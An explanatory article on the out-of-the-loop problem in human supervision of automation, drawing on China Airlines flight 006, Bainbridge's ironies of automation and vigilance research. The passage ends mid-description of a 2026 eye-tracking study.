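# The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem in Supervisory Control

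## What does it mean to be out of the loop?

In supervisory control, a computer runs a process while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Airline pilots work this way for most of a long flight, as do many refinery and power station operators. People in this position often notice a failure late, misread it, or handle the controls badly once they take over. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

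### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco and nearly ten hours out of Taipei. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), describes what happened next almost second by second.

In light turbulence, the automatic throttle system had cut power on all four engines. At 10:11:10 it began to restore power. Three engines responded, but the No. 4 engine, the outer one on the right wing, stayed near idle and flamed out about a minute and a half later. A 747 in this state swings and rolls toward the dead engine, and a pilot corrects this mainly with the rudder. The autopilot could not control the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel, which works the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, and it turned the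 wheel further to the left as the aircraft slowed from 251 to 221 knots.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | about 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | wings level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, then back to centre | 64° right |

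The captain spent this time on the engine and then, increasingly, on the falling airspeed. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. He could not regain control until it came out of cloud at about 11,000 feet, and he levelled off at about 9,500. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured, and the aircraft lost large parts of its horizontal tail.

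The Board found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. For 3 minutes and 40 seconds, in the Board's words, he "allowed himself to remain removed from the 'control loop'". Until about 10:14, the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, looked nearly normal, and the heading had drifted by only about 4°. Only the airspeed and the control wheel showed how bad things were getting, and he did not regularly scan the wheel or have his hands on it.

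The Board thought that the captain would "probably" have noticed the growing imbalance if his hands had been on the controls. This judgement is hypothetical, although the procedure in his training manual was to trim the rudder and disconnect the autopilot after an engine failure. Fatigue is another plausible explanation, since it was 02:14 in Taipei, but the Board considered it and found that the captain's behaviour did not support it. The loss of thrust was also recoverable. On two flights in the preceding days, crews of the same aircraft had lost thrust on the same engine at similar heights and restarted it lower down.

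Later accounts have misreported the case. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the airline as Air China and the year as 1989, and says that the autopilot compensated with the rudder until the autopilot failed. In fact, the autopilot did not use the rudder or fail. It worked as designed, up to the limit of what it could do, and then the captain switched it off. The out-of-the-loop problem can therefore arise even when the automation works as designed.

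### The loop

In a control loop, the controller senses the state of the process, decides what to do, acts, and observes the result, which informs the next decision. A pilot flying by hand after an engine failure sees the nose swing right, decides on left rudder, presses the pedal, and watches whether the swing stops. By pressing the pedal, the pilot also learns how uneven the thrust is, because more uneven thrust requires more rudder.

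When an autopilot closes the loop, it takes over all four steps. The person no longer has to decide or act, so they lose the information that came from acting. They can only watch the instruments, and nothing forces them to look at the right one. The captain of flight 006 had only visual cues to the state of his aircraft, and the most informative was the control wheel, which a pilot flying manually would have been holding.

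In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) found one of the earliest uses of the phrase "out of the loop" in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. They also point out that a task usually has several nested loops. A driver steers and brakes from moment to moment, plans manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds or minutes, and chooses a route over minutes or hours. A person can hand the innermost loop to a computer and keep control of the outer ones.

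Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced the idea of supervisory control while looking for ways to operate vehicles and mechanical arms under the sea. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), they judged fully autonomous robots to be out of reach, so they proposed that a person allocate tasks to the machine and then monitor it. In the strict definition, which the encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes from Sheridan, the operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information" from a computer, which closes the loop through its own sensors and actuators.

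In a text on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) website, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. The crew of flight 006 had programmed the route, altitude and speed hours earlier, so they had little to do but monitor until the engine failed. They then had to diagnose the problem and intervene within four minutes.

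Monitoring is one part of supervising, although many authors use the two words interchangeably. Kaber and Endsley distinguish them and add another role, the passive information processor. A monitor waits for a critical event, such as a temperature gauge passing a certain mark, and only has to judge whether the process is normal. A supervisor can also choose a plan for dealing with a fault, direct the system to a new goal, or shift work between person and computer from moment to moment. A passive information processor follows what another controller, human or computer, is doing and accepts or rejects it. This last role is close to supervising, since Kaber and Endsley describe supervisors too as agreeing or disagreeing with the computer. In all three roles, the person stays out of direct control while things go well but must take it when they do not.

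### Situation awareness and levels of automation

Researchers mostly call what such a person loses situation awareness. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (2000), Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. For flight 006, level 1 would have been seeing that the wheel stood at 22.9° left. Level 2 would have been understanding that the autopilot could not turn it any further. Level 3 would have been foreseeing that the aircraft would roll right as it slowed further.

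A person can fail at one level but not another. Endsley's example is a Boeing 757 that crashed on its approach to Cali, Colombia. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo and entered "R" into the flight computer, whose database assigned that letter to a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned away from Cali. More than a minute passed before the pilots saw they were off course, and they needed several more minutes to work out what the automation was doing. Endsley counts those minutes as a loss of level 2, because the pilots could see the deviation but could not explain it.

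Asking people afterwards what they knew is unreliable, since by then they know how things turned out. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) avoids this by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the displays and questioning participants about its state at that moment. Kaber and Endsley used it with thirty students who had to eliminate coloured boxes moving toward the centre of a screen. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the simulation froze three times, at random points, for questions about perception, comprehension and projection.

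Automation affected only comprehension, and partly in the opposite direction from what flight 006 would suggest. Students understood the priority and status of their tasks better when the computer chose the strategy, or shared the choice, than when they did everything by hand. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the lighter workload. Ten minutes of a screen game is very different from ten hours in a cockpit, but the result is a reason not to assume that all automation reduces awareness.

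How much it costs may depend on which parts of the job the computer takes, and for that researchers speak of levels of automation. According to Wickens, Hollands and colleagues, in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance* (2015), Sheridan and Verplank were the first to propose a scale of ten such levels. Endsley and Kaber later drew up a different ten-level scale, which divides a task into four functions and assigns each to the person, the computer or both. Five of its levels show the idea:

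| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting one | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

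In the box game, a student at level 3 worked out a strategy and queued up targets, and the computer then eliminated them in order. At level 9 the computer did all of that and the student shared only the monitoring. (Endsley and Kaber's "supervisory control" is therefore one step on a scale, and narrower than Sheridan's, which covers many ways of dividing the work.)

### The problem and its causes

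The out-of-the-loop performance problem is that people who have been monitoring automation are less able to detect its failure, understand it and take over. According to Kaber and Endsley, these operators respond more slowly to a malfunction than people who were in active control, may not know which corrective action is needed, and may have lost the manual skill to carry it out.

Flight 006 had elements of each. The captain did not realize how far the aircraft had banked until he disconnected the autopilot. In the dive, the crew believed that their attitude indicators had failed, although all three gave the same reading, and the flight engineer wrongly concluded that the other three engines had also flamed out. The flight recorder shows that ten seconds after the captain took over, the wheel was turned 59° to the right while the aircraft was rolling right. The Board concluded that his inputs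 had most probably made matters worse.

That last fact does not prove that the captain's skill had faded. He had 15,494 flying hours and had become disoriented in cloud, which can happen to any pilot. China Airlines did not train its crews to recover from unusual attitudes, and the simulator courses of the major US airlines were similar. He had practised engine failures only in the simulator and had never had one in flight. It is hard to tell from an accident report whether a pilot's skill had decayed, or whether he had never had it or had only rehearsed it.

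Kaber and Endsley attribute the three effects to four causes, which work on very different timescales. Some develop within a shift. Attention to rare signals declines during a long watch (the vigilance decrement), and a person who is busy with something else may check a reliable machine less than the task requires (complacency). A person can lose situation awareness in a minute or two, as happened over the Pacific, and Endsley and Kiris tested in a 1995 experiment how much passive watching contributes to this loss. Skill decay, which Lisanne Bainbridge made part of her case against careless automation in 1983, takes months or longer. Complacency can also develop slowly, because a person may start a shift with trust built up over years of faultless operation.

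An hour-long simulator experiment can detect a lapse of attention, but it can show almost nothing about how a year of monitoring affects an operator's manual skills. The remedies also differ, because a rest break may help a bored operator, while one who is out of practice needs practice.

### In, on and out of the loop

Kaber and Endsley treat anyone removed from direct, real-time control as out of the loop, even someone who monitors the system closely. Merat and colleagues, researchers from universities, carmakers and government bodies in Europe, North America and Japan, disagreed among themselves about what "the loop" was. They settled on definitions for driving based on whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and whether the driver monitors the situation.

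A driver who physically controls the car and monitors the driving is in the loop. A driver who has handed over physical control but still monitors is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, so someone who steers while absorbed in a phone is out of the loop even in a car with no automation. Outside driving, people often also use "in the loop" for anyone who must approve each action before the computer takes it.

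Merat and colleagues require a monitoring driver to understand the situation and how it will develop, which is in effect situation awareness. This makes low awareness part of the definition of being out of the loop, whereas Kaber and Endsley treat it as a possible consequence. Under the older definition, researchers can ask whether taking people off the controls makes them less aware, and the students with the coloured boxes show that it does not always do so. The newer definition changes that question to how easily a person slips from being on the loop to being out of it.

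Merat and colleagues add that these are degrees of engagement along a continuum, which fits what happened in the cockpit of flight 006. The first officer had no more physical control than the captain, but he noticed the falling speed and the bank. The NTSB judged his monitoring timely, though by his own account he mentioned the bank only after the autopilot was off. The captain was also monitoring throughout, but he had lost track of the roll while following the airspeed closely.

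## Why did Bainbridge think automation makes the operator's job harder?

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating most of a job can leave the operator with a harder one. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had studied how people run industrial plants and took most of her examples from them, with a few from the cockpit. She used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. She thought automation could make the operator more important, although designers expected the opposite.

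### What the designer leaves over

Bainbridge was responding to designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and want to eliminate them. She argued that designers make mistakes too, and that these can be a major source of operating problems, though she gave no figures because people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. More importantly, designers can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator keeps all the remaining tasks, whether or not they make a sensible job.

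In practice, automation leaves the operator to monitor the process and take over when needed. Bainbridge thought that to take over, operators need manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state, and that they get all three by running the process themselves.

Bainbridge's example of manual skill is moving a process from one steady level to another, such as a higher temperature. Experienced operators make as few adjustments as they can and raise the temperature smoothly and quickly, while inexperienced operators leave it swinging around the target. Experienced operators know how far to turn the control and when, so they don't need to wait to see the effect of each step. According to Bainbridge, this sense of amount and timing suffers most from lack of use. A once-skilled operator who has since only monitored the process may therefore control it like a beginner.

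The swinging also makes the original fault harder to find. An operator who sees the temperature climbing too fast cannot tell whether the equipment is faulty or he has turned the control too far. Either way, he has to correct it, which is extra work. Bainbridge argued that he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, because he took over only when something had already gone wrong.

Operators also need new ideas for handling an unusual fault, and they can only work these out if they know how the process behaves. But people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge compared rarely used knowledge to a school subject one has not thought about since the exam. She doubted that classroom theory could make up for the lack of use, because without practical exercises people would not understand much of it or remember it.

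Operators need time to build a picture of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. In that time they learn the current readings and also work out predictions and decisions they can use later. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has not had this time to prepare.

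Bainbridge had found evidence for this in an earlier study, *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974). She asked experienced operators and university students to think aloud while they shared out electricity among five simulated steel furnaces, keeping within a fixed allowance for each half-hour. Beginners cut the power as soon as usage ran too high. Experienced operators first checked whether a furnace was about to enter a stage that needed little power, since the drop might bring the total back within the allowance without any cut. They often worked from memory instead of rereading the panel.

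This evidence is weaker than it looks. The two groups differed little in measurements of how they used the controls, so the evidence for a better picture came mainly from what the operators said. The picture could also mislead them, because an operator might make a planned change after another furnace had made it unnecessary. But the study suggests that the picture comes more from making decisions than from moving controls, since people running the furnaces by hand made only nine or ten control actions an hour. Someone monitoring an automatic version would have about as little to do by hand but would make none of the decisions.

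### Why monitoring is no easier

Bainbridge pointed out that if operators only watch the plant and call a supervisor when something looks wrong, the supervisor will be out of practice too. She also concluded from Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments that people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can be used to detect problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

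Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If a tank springs a leak while a controller holds its level constant, the controller compensates by opening the inlet valve further. An operator watching the level sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. The autopilot of flight 006 compensated in much the same way with the control wheel for more than a minute. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

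### The "impossible task"

Bainbridge also argued that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", which would hold even for operators who never got bored or out of practice. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If someone can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it faster, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more exactly. The operator therefore cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should count when the two disagree.

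A person cannot repeat the computer's work at the computer's speed, as Bainbridge says, but many useful checks do not require that. Pilots can check an automatic throttle by comparing the airspeed with the speed they selected, without recalculating any of its commands. Barry Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) describes a Boeing 737 that crashed on its approach to Amsterdam in 2009 after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. The pilots had selected 144 knots, but the speed fell to 107. The crew did not make this easy check in time, which is a failure of attention.

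People can also check whether the computer is solving the right problem. On the cruise ship *Crown Princess*, another of Strauch's cases, the captain and his deputy gave the navigation system a sea state that did not match actual conditions. Noticing the mismatch did not require calculating better than the system.

Other checks can be done afterwards. *Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013) describes a laboratory market in which people traded alongside software, some of which had a bug that made it trade at prices far from equilibrium. Nobody spotted the bug during trading, but the experimenters found it when they analysed the data. Checking afterwards only helps if the fault doesn't do serious damage in the meantime. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before it stopped a faulty program. The exact cause is uncertain.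 In the analysis that Baxter and Cartlidge find most convincing, Knight had mistakenly released its test software onto the live exchange, and this software gave the traders no information about profit and loss. If so, a running total of the losses might have been enough to alert them.

Bainbridge argued that if operators must follow each decision in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also asked whose decision should count. Part of the answer is that even a computer that is better on average can be wrong when the operator knows something its sensors do not pick up. But operators can recognise such a case only if they know the process and its current state, and those who only monitor are likely to lack this knowledge if the rest of her argument is right.

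### Borrowed skill

Bainbridge also noted that many of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had previously run plants by hand. She reported a concern that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Until these operators retired, their skill at stepping in when the automation failed, learned from running plants by hand, would make an automated plant's record look better than it should.

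Operators get practice from handling alarms, so those whose system hardly ever fails get almost none. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She proposed short spells of manual control or simulator practice, but noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so instructors have to teach general strategies for dealing with one.

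She also thought the job left to the operator was one of the worst types, very boring but with a lot of responsibility. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Which premises need testing?

Part of the argument is close to true by definition, because someone has to do the tasks the designer cannot automate. The rest is mostly claims about people, which Bainbridge supported more with plausible examples than with measurements. Experiments are needed to show how fast manual skill fades, whether attention fails within half an hour in a real job, how much less operators understand about a process when they monitor it than when they control it, and whether more reliable automation leaves people worse at handling its failures.

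The answers may depend on the task. Kaber and Endsley's box game was one exception, and Bainbridge cited mixed results. In one study, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but in more depth when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things. So the harm from automation seems to depend partly on what else the operator has to do.

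### Strauch's assessment

Strauch worked for the NTSB and took part in its investigation of flight 006. He looked back at Bainbridge's paper, judged that the ironies she described were still unresolved, and matched them to later accidents.

The *Crown Princess* began to wander off its heading after the two captains entered the wrong sea-state setting. They raised the steering limit to silence an alarm, which made the wandering worse, and then left the second mate in charge. He saw the turns growing, switched to manual steering, and put the ship into wider and wider swings until it heeled 24°. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board. The second mate closely resembles Bainbridge's operator who sets the process oscillating, but he did not know about the captains' settings, so the accident is better evidence of an operator not knowing the system's state than of faded skill.

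In another of Strauch's cases, the supervisors were little help, as Bainbridge had predicted. When an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, controllers in Edmonton spent over 17 hours misreading the alarms as a harmless break in the flow. The supervisors they called in agreed. The controllers started the pumps twice, which pushed more oil out through the rupture.

Strauch also described ironies that Bainbridge had not, including that automation can hide an operator's weak skills. The captain of an airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two qualifying flight tests and passed each on the second attempt. He usually flew instrument approaches with the autopilot, which did not control airspeed. On an approach in snow, without outside visual cues, he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled.

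Accidents chosen to fit an argument cannot show how common the problem is. In *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) admit the same limitation in their own review of published cases. Strauch also misreports flight 006, writing that the autopilot disengaged itself when it reached its limit.

Strauch expected the ironies to last, because nobody can guarantee a system free of surprises, and so the public will want people in charge of it. But he noted that accidents had become rarer. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. When he wrote in 2017, the most recent fatal crash of a commercial jet there had been in 2013. He said this might be chance, but thought it more likely that better equipment, procedures, oversight and training had made flying safer.

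Bainbridge could be right even if automation reduces accidents, because her argument is about the operators. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manually run system has 100 serious faults a year and its operators mishandle 10% of them, causing 10 accidents. Automation cuts the faults to 5, but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 40% of those, causing 2 accidents. The system is much safer, even though its operators are four times as likely to mishandle a fault when one occurs.

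### Are the usual remedies part of the problem?

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, use the idea of irony to criticise the field itself. They write that human factors engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to suppress variation in how people work. In their view this variation keeps systems running, because no designer can foresee the conditions in which people will use a system. Anaesthetic teams, for example, had to rearrange a new monitoring display before each heart operation, and came to call the rearranged version the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker also cite evidence that breaking a procedure can be safer than following it in unusual situations.

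Hollnagel and Dekker add that Bainbridge did not explicitly address the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can replace a person without side effects. She did not use the term, but she rejected the practice of giving each task to whichever of the two does it better, because it ignores how the person and computer work together. She also wrote that procedures cannot cover every possibility, and found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. On these points, Hollnagel and Dekker extend her argument more than they correct it.

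Hollnagel and Dekker's case against the remedies is less convincing. Strauch attributes part of the fall in accidents to training, procedures, and displays that warn pilots of high ground, and Hollnagel and Dekker give no accident figures to counter this. Their example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes supports more training, because they fault the manufacturer for insisting that pilots of earlier 737s needed none and note that nobody had told the pilots about the software that forced the nose down.

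Not all variation is useful. The expert operator Bainbridge describes varies less than the beginner, who makes the temperature swing, and running a plant takes that steadiness as well as the ability to improvise. Hollnagel and Dekker partly agree, since they want to keep variation within acceptable limits. They suggest finding out how people really work by asking them questions such as what is the stupidest thing management makes them do, but they offer no data on whether this prevents accidents.

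## Why does attention fail when almost nothing happens?

Bainbridge based her half-hour limit on the work of Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist. In 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the Royal Air Force asked him to find out why the radar operators on its patrol aircraft were missing German submarines. The operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for the blip of a U-boat. According to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they had extensive training and every reason to try hard, but they missed more and more signals as the watch went on.

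### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a simple imitation of the job. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a 6-inch pointer that moved around a plain white face, one equal step every second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the participant had to report each skip. Participants watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

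Detections fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and researchers have since found it in many other tasks. In most of them, the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decrement. People who took the half-hour break recovered completely. Another group watched for two hours while expecting a telephone message, and waiting for it made them worse overall. But when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, their detections rose sharply. A third group had a second board showing an aircraft that would enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point, but this had no effect. Any explanation of the decrement has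 to account for the different effects of the message and the warning.

### What makes a watch harder

People detect more signals, and detect them faster, when signals are frequent. Observers who first train with frequent signals still do better after the signals become rare.

Events that are not signals, such as the ordinary steps of Mackworth's pointer, also affect performance. Observers do worse, and their performance usually declines more steeply, at 30 events a minute than at 5. This holds even when researchers add signals to the faster stream so that the proportion of signals is the same in both. This may be partly because slow, regular events let people rest in between. When Scerbo and colleagues made the timing irregular, so that observers had to watch continuously, performance fell.

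Memory load is another factor. In a simultaneous task, everything the observer needs is on the display, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the observer has to compare the display with a remembered standard, as when both lights dim together. Performance suffers more on successive tasks than on simultaneous ones when events come faster or at irregular times. Much of a supervisor's work can take either form. A pilot has a simultaneous task when comparing the airspeed with a marker at the selected speed, and a successive one when trying to notice that the control wheel is further over than it was a minute ago.

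The skip of Mackworth's pointer lasted a moment, whereas the control wheel of flight 006 stayed near its limit for about a minute. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of 75 years of research, reports that the psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the evidence in 1971 and concluded that detections do not decline when the signal stays on. Many automation failures leave a reading that stays wrong until someone intervenes. The danger in those cases is that the operator notices too late, and counts of missed signals are a poor measure of that delay.

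### Missing a signal or not reporting it

An observer can miss a signal because it looked no different from everything else, or because it looked slightly odd but not odd enough to report. Signal detection theory provides a way to separate these two causes. In this theory, every event, signal or not, produces a varying amount of evidence in the observer's mind. Signals produce more evidence on average, but the distributions for signals and non-signals overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

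Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between them, so a positive value means that the observer is reluctant to report. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate (the share of signals reported) and the false alarm rate (the share of non-signals reported):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

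*c* = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 85% becomes 1.04. As an invented example, an observer begins a watch with 85% hits and 5% false alarms. Then d′ is 1.04 − (−1.64), or 2.68, and *c* is 0.30. The table shows this observer's results at the start of the watch and two possible results at the end.

| Invented observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | *c* |
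|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| End, more reluctant to report | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| End, looking away a fifth of the time | 68% | 4% | 2.22 | 0.64 |

Hits drop by 15 points in the second row, mostly because the observer has become more reluctant to report signals. Sensitivity hardly changes. The fall in sensitivity alone would have left the hit rate at about 84%, while the shift in criterion alone would have lowered it to about 72%. False alarms also fall, which shows that the observer is more reluctant to report, though the drop in hits alone could look like failing attention.

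The third row shows a weakness of the method. This observer sees just as well as before and is just as willing to report, but looks away for a fifth of the time and reports nothing then. The formulas wrongly give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate make the same general point that periods of inattention are hard to distinguish from a change in both measures.

### What real observers do

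Both sides of the argument appeared early, in 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter during a watch while sensitivity stayed the same. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that paused briefly, found that sensitivity fell.

By 1977 there were about 30 further studies, roughly half of them in industry. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that a stricter criterion for reporting a signal nearly always explained at least part of the decline and often all of it. Where sensitivity did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%. Raja Parasuraman then worked out when this happens. In one of his experiments, people listened for 45 minutes either for a tone inside a burst of noise (the simultaneous task) or for a tone slightly louder than the others (the successive task). Hits and false alarms declined in every group, but sensitivity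 declined only in the group that did the successive task at the fast rate of 30 sounds a minute.

In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in the vast majority, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted no decline. The average decline was substantial, at 0.71 on a standardised scale.

Thomson and colleagues then argued that much of this was an artefact. Modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms, even at the start. If they then become more reluctant to report, hits fall but false alarms can hardly fall any further. If the invented observer made no false alarms throughout, the formula could not handle the zero, so the researcher would substitute a small value, say 0.5%. Sensitivity would then appear to fall from 3.61 to 3.10, five times the fall in the table, although the hit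 rates are the same in both cases.

To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in animals without four legs, which were similar enough to the targets to cause false alarms. When they compared only these lures with the targets, the criterion shifted but sensitivity did not. Fraulini and colleagues have disputed the argument on several grounds, and Klein and Feltmate think it ignores much of the older literature. They accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts but think it is unwarranted to dismiss them all.

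The most recent work gives more weight to the observer in the third row, who has lapses and misses even obvious signals. One experiment varied the strength of the signals to measure lapses separately, and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When other researchers applied the same method to a large existing data set, they found that the apparent loss of sensitivity was due to lapses.

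A clearer display helps a supervisor who cannot tell a fault from normal operation, but it does little for one who is not looking. A supervisor may also be reluctant to act, and that may be reasonable. People tend to expect too many signals at the start, and an analysis of 30 studies suggests that much of their growing reluctance comes from adjusting to how few there are. An operator who has learned that faults almost never occur is right to want more evidence before stopping a plant, but will also be slower to stop it when there is a fault.

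### Exhausted, bored or busy with something better

None of this explains why people lapse or become reluctant. One family of theories holds that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can restore it. Volunteers do find monitoring hard work. They rate vigilance tasks near the top of the standard workload scale, above mental arithmetic, and in one study their reported fatigue rose by 120% in 40 minutes. Stress hormones also rise. The resource theory also explains why fast events and memory load impair monitoring so much.

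The theory that attention fails because a mental resource runs out has trouble explaining the effect of Mackworth's telephone message. Performance jumped as soon as people were told to try harder, although such a message does not restore a depleted resource. If they were drawing on a reserve kept for emergencies, the resource had not been exhausted.

The opposite theory is that the task demands too little, so the mind wanders. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites studies in which people spent between 24% and 60% of their time thinking about something else. Their minds wandered more when a task was easy, long or monotonous. This theory explains the telephone's effect, since any interruption can bring a wandering mind back. But if boredom were the only cause, a faster stream of events should improve performance,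 and it usually makes it worse. Fisk and Schneider's results do not fit the theory either. They trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and these people showed no decline, although the task had presumably become even duller.

A third view treats attention as a choice. Watching a pointer keeps people from doing other things, and it seems less worthwhile the longer nothing happens. Jerison and Pickett wrote as early as 1963 about the observer's "decisions about whether or not to attend to the display". On this view, the high workload ratings measure the strain of making oneself continue a task that doesn't seem worthwhile. The view is supported by the finding that frustration was one of the two largest contributors to those ratings, along with mental demand. The danger zone is harder for this theory to explain, because telling people to expect more signals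 should have made watching more worthwhile. However, everyone knew that the aircraft was imaginary, which may have weakened that effect.

Experiments that make the task more complicated should help show whether attention fails from exhaustion or boredom, but their results conflict. Jerison gave people three displays instead of one, and their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, though the observers missed many signals throughout. Loeb and colleagues found that a small increase in mental demand helped, but a larger one brought the decline back.

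Klein and Feltmate think that each theory is partly right and that none will ever explain everything. That seems fair, but the choice theory has an unearned advantage because it can explain almost any result after the fact, unless the experimenter measures what the person would rather be doing.

### Pilots with time to think

Mind wandering is the explanation that researchers have studied most closely in pilots. Gouraud and colleagues describe a study in which Casner and Schooler had pilots fly approaches in a simulator, passing a series of beacons at altitudes given by an air traffic controller. The pilots had to report their position along the way, and at set times the experimenters asked what they were thinking about. At higher levels of automation, when the pilots had no need to interact with the system, they tended to think about things unrelated to the flight rather than plan ahead,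 as designers often hope they will. Pilots whose minds had wandered also forgot some of the position reports.

Forgetting a report is quite different from missing a failure, and pilots may daydream more in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. The study still shows that automation can reduce people's attention without tiring them.

In a later experiment, reported in *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2021) looked for the effect in the brain. Eighteen people supervised an automated drone for 55 minutes as it steered around obstacles, while also responding to occasional beeps. About every two minutes, a question on a second screen asked where their attention had been. In the 15 people whose data were usable, an early brain response to the beeps was weaker when they had been thinking about something unrelated, but not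 when they had been thinking about the task in general, such as how well they were doing. So a wandering mind may take in less of a signal from the start. The autopilot made only two errors in the whole session, which is realistic but too few to show whether mind wandering made people miss them.

### Telling a drifting operator from a tired one

The studies so far don't separate the effect of watching for a long time from the effect of having nothing to do, because the two usually occur together. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve volunteers monitored a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle. Altitude, speed, heading and flap position all fluctuated slightly. Occasionally, the autopilot made a larger change to one of them, lasting three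 seconds. Participants had to mark the autopilot as wrong if this change went in a different direction from the previous one.

The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. Short waits were the most common, in proportions chosen so that a change did not become more likely as a wait went on. Long and short waits occurred throughout the session, so the researchers could compare the effect of a long wait with the effect of a long time spent working.

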